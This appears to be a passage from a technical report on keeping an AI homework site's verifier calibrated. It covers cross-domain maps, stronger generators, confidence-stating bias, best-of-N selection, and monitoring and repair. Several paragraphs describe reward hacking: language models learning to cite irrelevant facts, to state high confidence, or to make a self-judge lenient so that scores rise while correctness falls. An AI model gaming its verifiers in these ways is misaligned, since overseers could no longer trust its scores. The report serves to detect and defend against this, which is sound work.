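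A map fitted on one subject sometimes works on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor's map, fitted on mathematics, lowered the ECE of their main verifier on all four other subjects they tried, but the same procedure made a second verifier, built on the same language model, worse on all four. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a Platt map from another domain worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities as a judge, while one fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved them. The change in a judge's accuracy between domains did not reliably predict whether the old map would do harm. The site should therefore label some answers in each new subject, even if the ranking there still looks good.

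### A new language model

A stronger language model gets more answers right, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones, while accepting only a slightly larger share of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger.

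Suppose the homework site's verifier has those two rejection rates and accepts 90% of correct answers, whichever language model wrote them. The old model is right half the time, and 74% of its accepted answers are correct. The site then switches to a model that is right 80% of the time. A base-rate correction would raise the confidence in accepted answers to 92%, but only 81% of them are correct. Acceptance now provides almost no information, since 80% of all the new model's answers are correct.

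Before switching models, the site should label some of the new model's answers and refit the map. Labeling takes little work when a program can check the final answers.

### Answers that state high confidence

Some reward models score an answer higher because it states high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models clearly preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better of two different answers had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than without the added lines.

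On the homework site, such a line could directly distort the confidence estimate. If it lowers an answer's energy from 0 to −2, the Platt curve raises the confidence from 0.70 to 0.87, even though the solution is the same. If the line is added to every answer, the ranking may stay the same, and refitting the curve will correct the probabilities. But if it is added to only some answers, wrong answers can rank above correct ones.

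Training against such a reward model also encourages the language model to claim high confidence. Leng and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences mostly stated high confidence scores, while their earlier versions used a wider range. A student might then see a confident solution next to a high figure from the site and treat them as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the solution's stated confidence helped produce the figure.

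Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The homework site could use a simpler fix and delete the stated confidence from each answer before scoring it. The experiment tested added numbers, so it doesn't show whether phrases such as "clearly" have the same effect. The site can test a phrase by scoring its labelled answers with and without it.

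### Why optimisation raises scores faster than correctness

A verifier's score depends partly on correctness and partly on other features, such as layout, length or a phrase that often appeared in correct training answers. Searching for high-scoring answers favors both correctness and these other features. The other features are often easier to produce, especially on questions the language model can't solve.

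For best-of-N, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality:

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N.

V is the variance of the score's errors, λ is the share of the score's total variance that comes from real differences in quality, and m_N is the expected largest value among N standard normal draws. The formula assumes normally distributed scores. With V = 1 and λ = 0.5, the overstatement is 0.73 for 4 samples, 1.25 for 16 and 1.66 for 64.

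A calibration map already allows for ordinary errors in the score. But picking the best of many answers changes the mix of questions, as in the earlier best-of-N example, and also relies on scores that are rare in the calibration set. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 samples, half of the selected answers have scores in about the top 1%. A map fitted to 1,000 single answers has only about ten labels in that range.

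Accuracy may even fall as scores reach the very top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen when rewards are normally distributed. If correct answers have a higher average reward but wrong answers' rewards vary more, the best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best correct one. This happens at roughly

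N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, N is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 7. Platt scaling would miss the problem entirely, because its curve keeps rising after the true accuracy has started to fall.

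Gui and colleagues found that such failures are uncommon. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, and the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average in only six, all of which involved writing code. In three of those six, picking the best of 32 answers gave 8 to 17 percentage points fewer correct programs than using a single answer. They used labelled answers to choose a limit on N, the number of answers sampled, and checked it on other questions. For the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points over best-of-32. A site can run the same check before it increases the number of samples.

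Unlike selection, training changes which answers the language model writes. Suppose the model learns a layout that the verifier gives low energy, and 100 wrong answers in the running data move from energy 4 to energy −4. The model is still right 64% of the time, but the isotonic map's average confidence rises from 0.64 to 0.72. At energy −4, the map gives a confidence of 0.94, but only 188 of 300 answers (63%) are correct. AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.60. A stricter threshold would not remove these wrong answers, because they now have the best scores.

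### Measurements during training

Few studies measure a verifier's calibration while a language model trains against it. Agnihotri and Kapoor did, by recording whether each of 25,600 training answers was correct. Their verifier had an ECE of 0.074, and its average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. A second verifier built on the same language model had an ECE of 0.141. Neither verifier's calibration map was fitted on answers from the model being trained. The result shows that calibration can survive some optimisation, but it comes from one short run of the researchers' own system.

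Problems have appeared in longer training runs. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier that compares answers with a reference. On a fixed set of difficult cases, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But when they trained a language model against it, the verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's grading after about 450 steps. The original verifier, which had scored lower on the fixed cases, did not fail in this way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model trained against a weak judge reached its best score on a separate medical test at step 200. By step 450, it had lost a quarter of its improvement, while a model trained against a stronger judge was still improving.

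Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to cite extra, irrelevant facts. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A test before training had already revealed this weakness, with the verifier preferring the worse explanation in 21% of prepared pairs. Most of the verifiers were deliberately flawed programs, so learned ones may fail less or in other ways. Using an ordinary language model as a judge did no harm in this experiment.

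Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but a mistake that the language model can learn to trigger becomes more common as training continues. The risk is greater if the same model writes and judges the answers, because training can raise the reward just by making the judge more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained this way without safeguards lost about 19 points on an instruction-following test.

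### A monitoring routine

The homework site needs a steady supply of labels from live use:

1. For every answer, record the energy, the confidence, the subject, whether the site showed it, and the versions of the language model, prompt and verifier.
2. Each month, draw a random sample from every confidence band, including the highest band and the declined answers. A teacher grades them without seeing the confidence.
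3. Compare the share correct with the average confidence in each band, and by subject where there are enough labels.
4. Weight the bands back to their normal frequencies to estimate the base rate and AUROC.

Mistakes in the highest confidence band do the most harm, and an optimised language model's mistakes collect there. Without labels for declined answers, the site's operators could not tell whether it had become too cautious, or estimate the base rate among questions it no longer answers.

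#### Labels needed to detect a fall from 95% to 90%

Suppose the answers in the top band used to be correct p₀ = 95% of the time, and the site wants to notice a fall to p₁ = 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))² = (0.611 / 0.05)² ≈ 149.

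Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact binomial calculation requires slightly more labels. With 170 labels, the site should raise an alarm at 14 or more errors. That many errors occur 4.7% of the time if accuracy is still 95%, and 81% of the time if it has fallen to 90%. Catching the fall 90% of the time takes about 235 labels. If the old figure of 95% is an estimate from a similar sample, the site needs about 340 labels in each period to catch the fall 80% of the time.

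All of these labels must come from the band in question. If the top band holds a fifth of all answers, a simple random sample would need 850 labels to include 170 from it, so the site samples each band separately.

Replacing the teacher with an AI judge may save less than it seems. At the error rates Iyengar measured on MATH500, a fall from 95% to 90% would look like a fall from 91% to 89%, and detecting it would take about 1,200 labels.

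Monthly tests also produce false alarms. Even if nothing changes, twelve tests have a 44% chance of producing at least one. After an alarm, the site should label a second sample before changing the map, but it can immediately become more cautious about showing answers.

#### Refitting, retraining and abstaining

| What the labels show | Repair |
|---|---|
| The same log-odds error in every band, with AUROC unchanged | Apply the base-rate correction |
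| Different errors between bands, with AUROC about the same | Refit the map |
| Errors in one subject only | Refit that subject's offset |
| Much lower AUROC, or top-scoring answers that are no more accurate than the next group | Retrain the verifier, then fit a new map |

A refit with one or two adjustable numbers may need only a hundred or so recent labels. Retraining takes more, and the new training data should include wrong answers that the old verifier scored highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains reward models without new labels, by giving more weight to old pairs of answers that the current language model is more likely to write than the original model was. This improved the final language models on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't correct the verifier's scores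 for a new kind of wrong answer that never appears in the old pairs, so the homework site would still need fresh labels after a failure like the one at energy −4.

Until the repair is ready, the site should decline more questions. If most errors are in answers with middling scores, it can raise the threshold. If the best-scoring answers are wrong too often, it should stop showing answers from the affected language model or return to the previous version. It can start showing answers again once a new labelled sample passes the same binomial test that set the original threshold.
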